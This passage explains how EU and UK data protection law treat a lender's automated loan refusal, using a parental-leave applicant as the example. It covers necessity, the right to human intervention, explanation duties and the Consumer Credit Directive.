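The applicant on 1,480 euros, who is about to return from parental leave, has received his refusal. The table shows his position in Dublin and Belfast if the lender has no reviewer and its rule does not count as human involvement.

| | Dublin (EU GDPR) | Belfast (UK GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| What lets the lender automate | Usually the contract exception, if it can show necessity | An ordinary lawful basis, since the rule uses no special categories of data |
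| What the applicant can ask for afterwards | Human intervention, a chance to give his view and to contest the refusal | The same, plus information about the decision as a separate safeguard |
| How much the lender must explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied, under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Meaningful information about the logic; UK courts may consider the EU judgment but need not follow it |
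| What the lender must do before launch | Design for data protection and assess the impact | The same duties, under the UK versions of Articles 25 and 35 |

In Dublin, the lender must first show that automating the decision is necessary. It can cite the volume of applications and the fact that its rule uses very little data. If it fails to show necessity, the refusal is unlawful even if the lender handles every later step correctly. In Belfast, the lender can go directly to the safeguards without showing necessity.

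In both cities, the applicant can then send a letter from his employer confirming his return to full pay. The complaints handler must be able to grant the loan based on that letter. If the lender's instructions allow her only to check whether 1,480 is less than 1,500, she repeats the software's work, and the applicant has not received the human intervention he is entitled to under either law.

The policy author's work determines how much the handler has to put right. If the impact assessment raised the problem of parental leave, the rule may already ask about it, in which case this applicant would not have needed to complain. If the programmer recorded how the code defines income, the handler can explain the refusal quickly. If nobody did either, she may have to find the person who wrote the code before she can tell the applicant why he was refused.

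If a court accepted the lender's argument that writing the rule was human involvement, the applicant in Dublin would lose his rights under Article 22. He could still rely on the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. It gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for an explanation, give their view and request a review of the decision. The processing does not have to be solely automated, so the right applies regardless of who wrote the rule. The directive does not apply in Belfast, where such a ruling would free the lender from all four safeguards in Article 22C.
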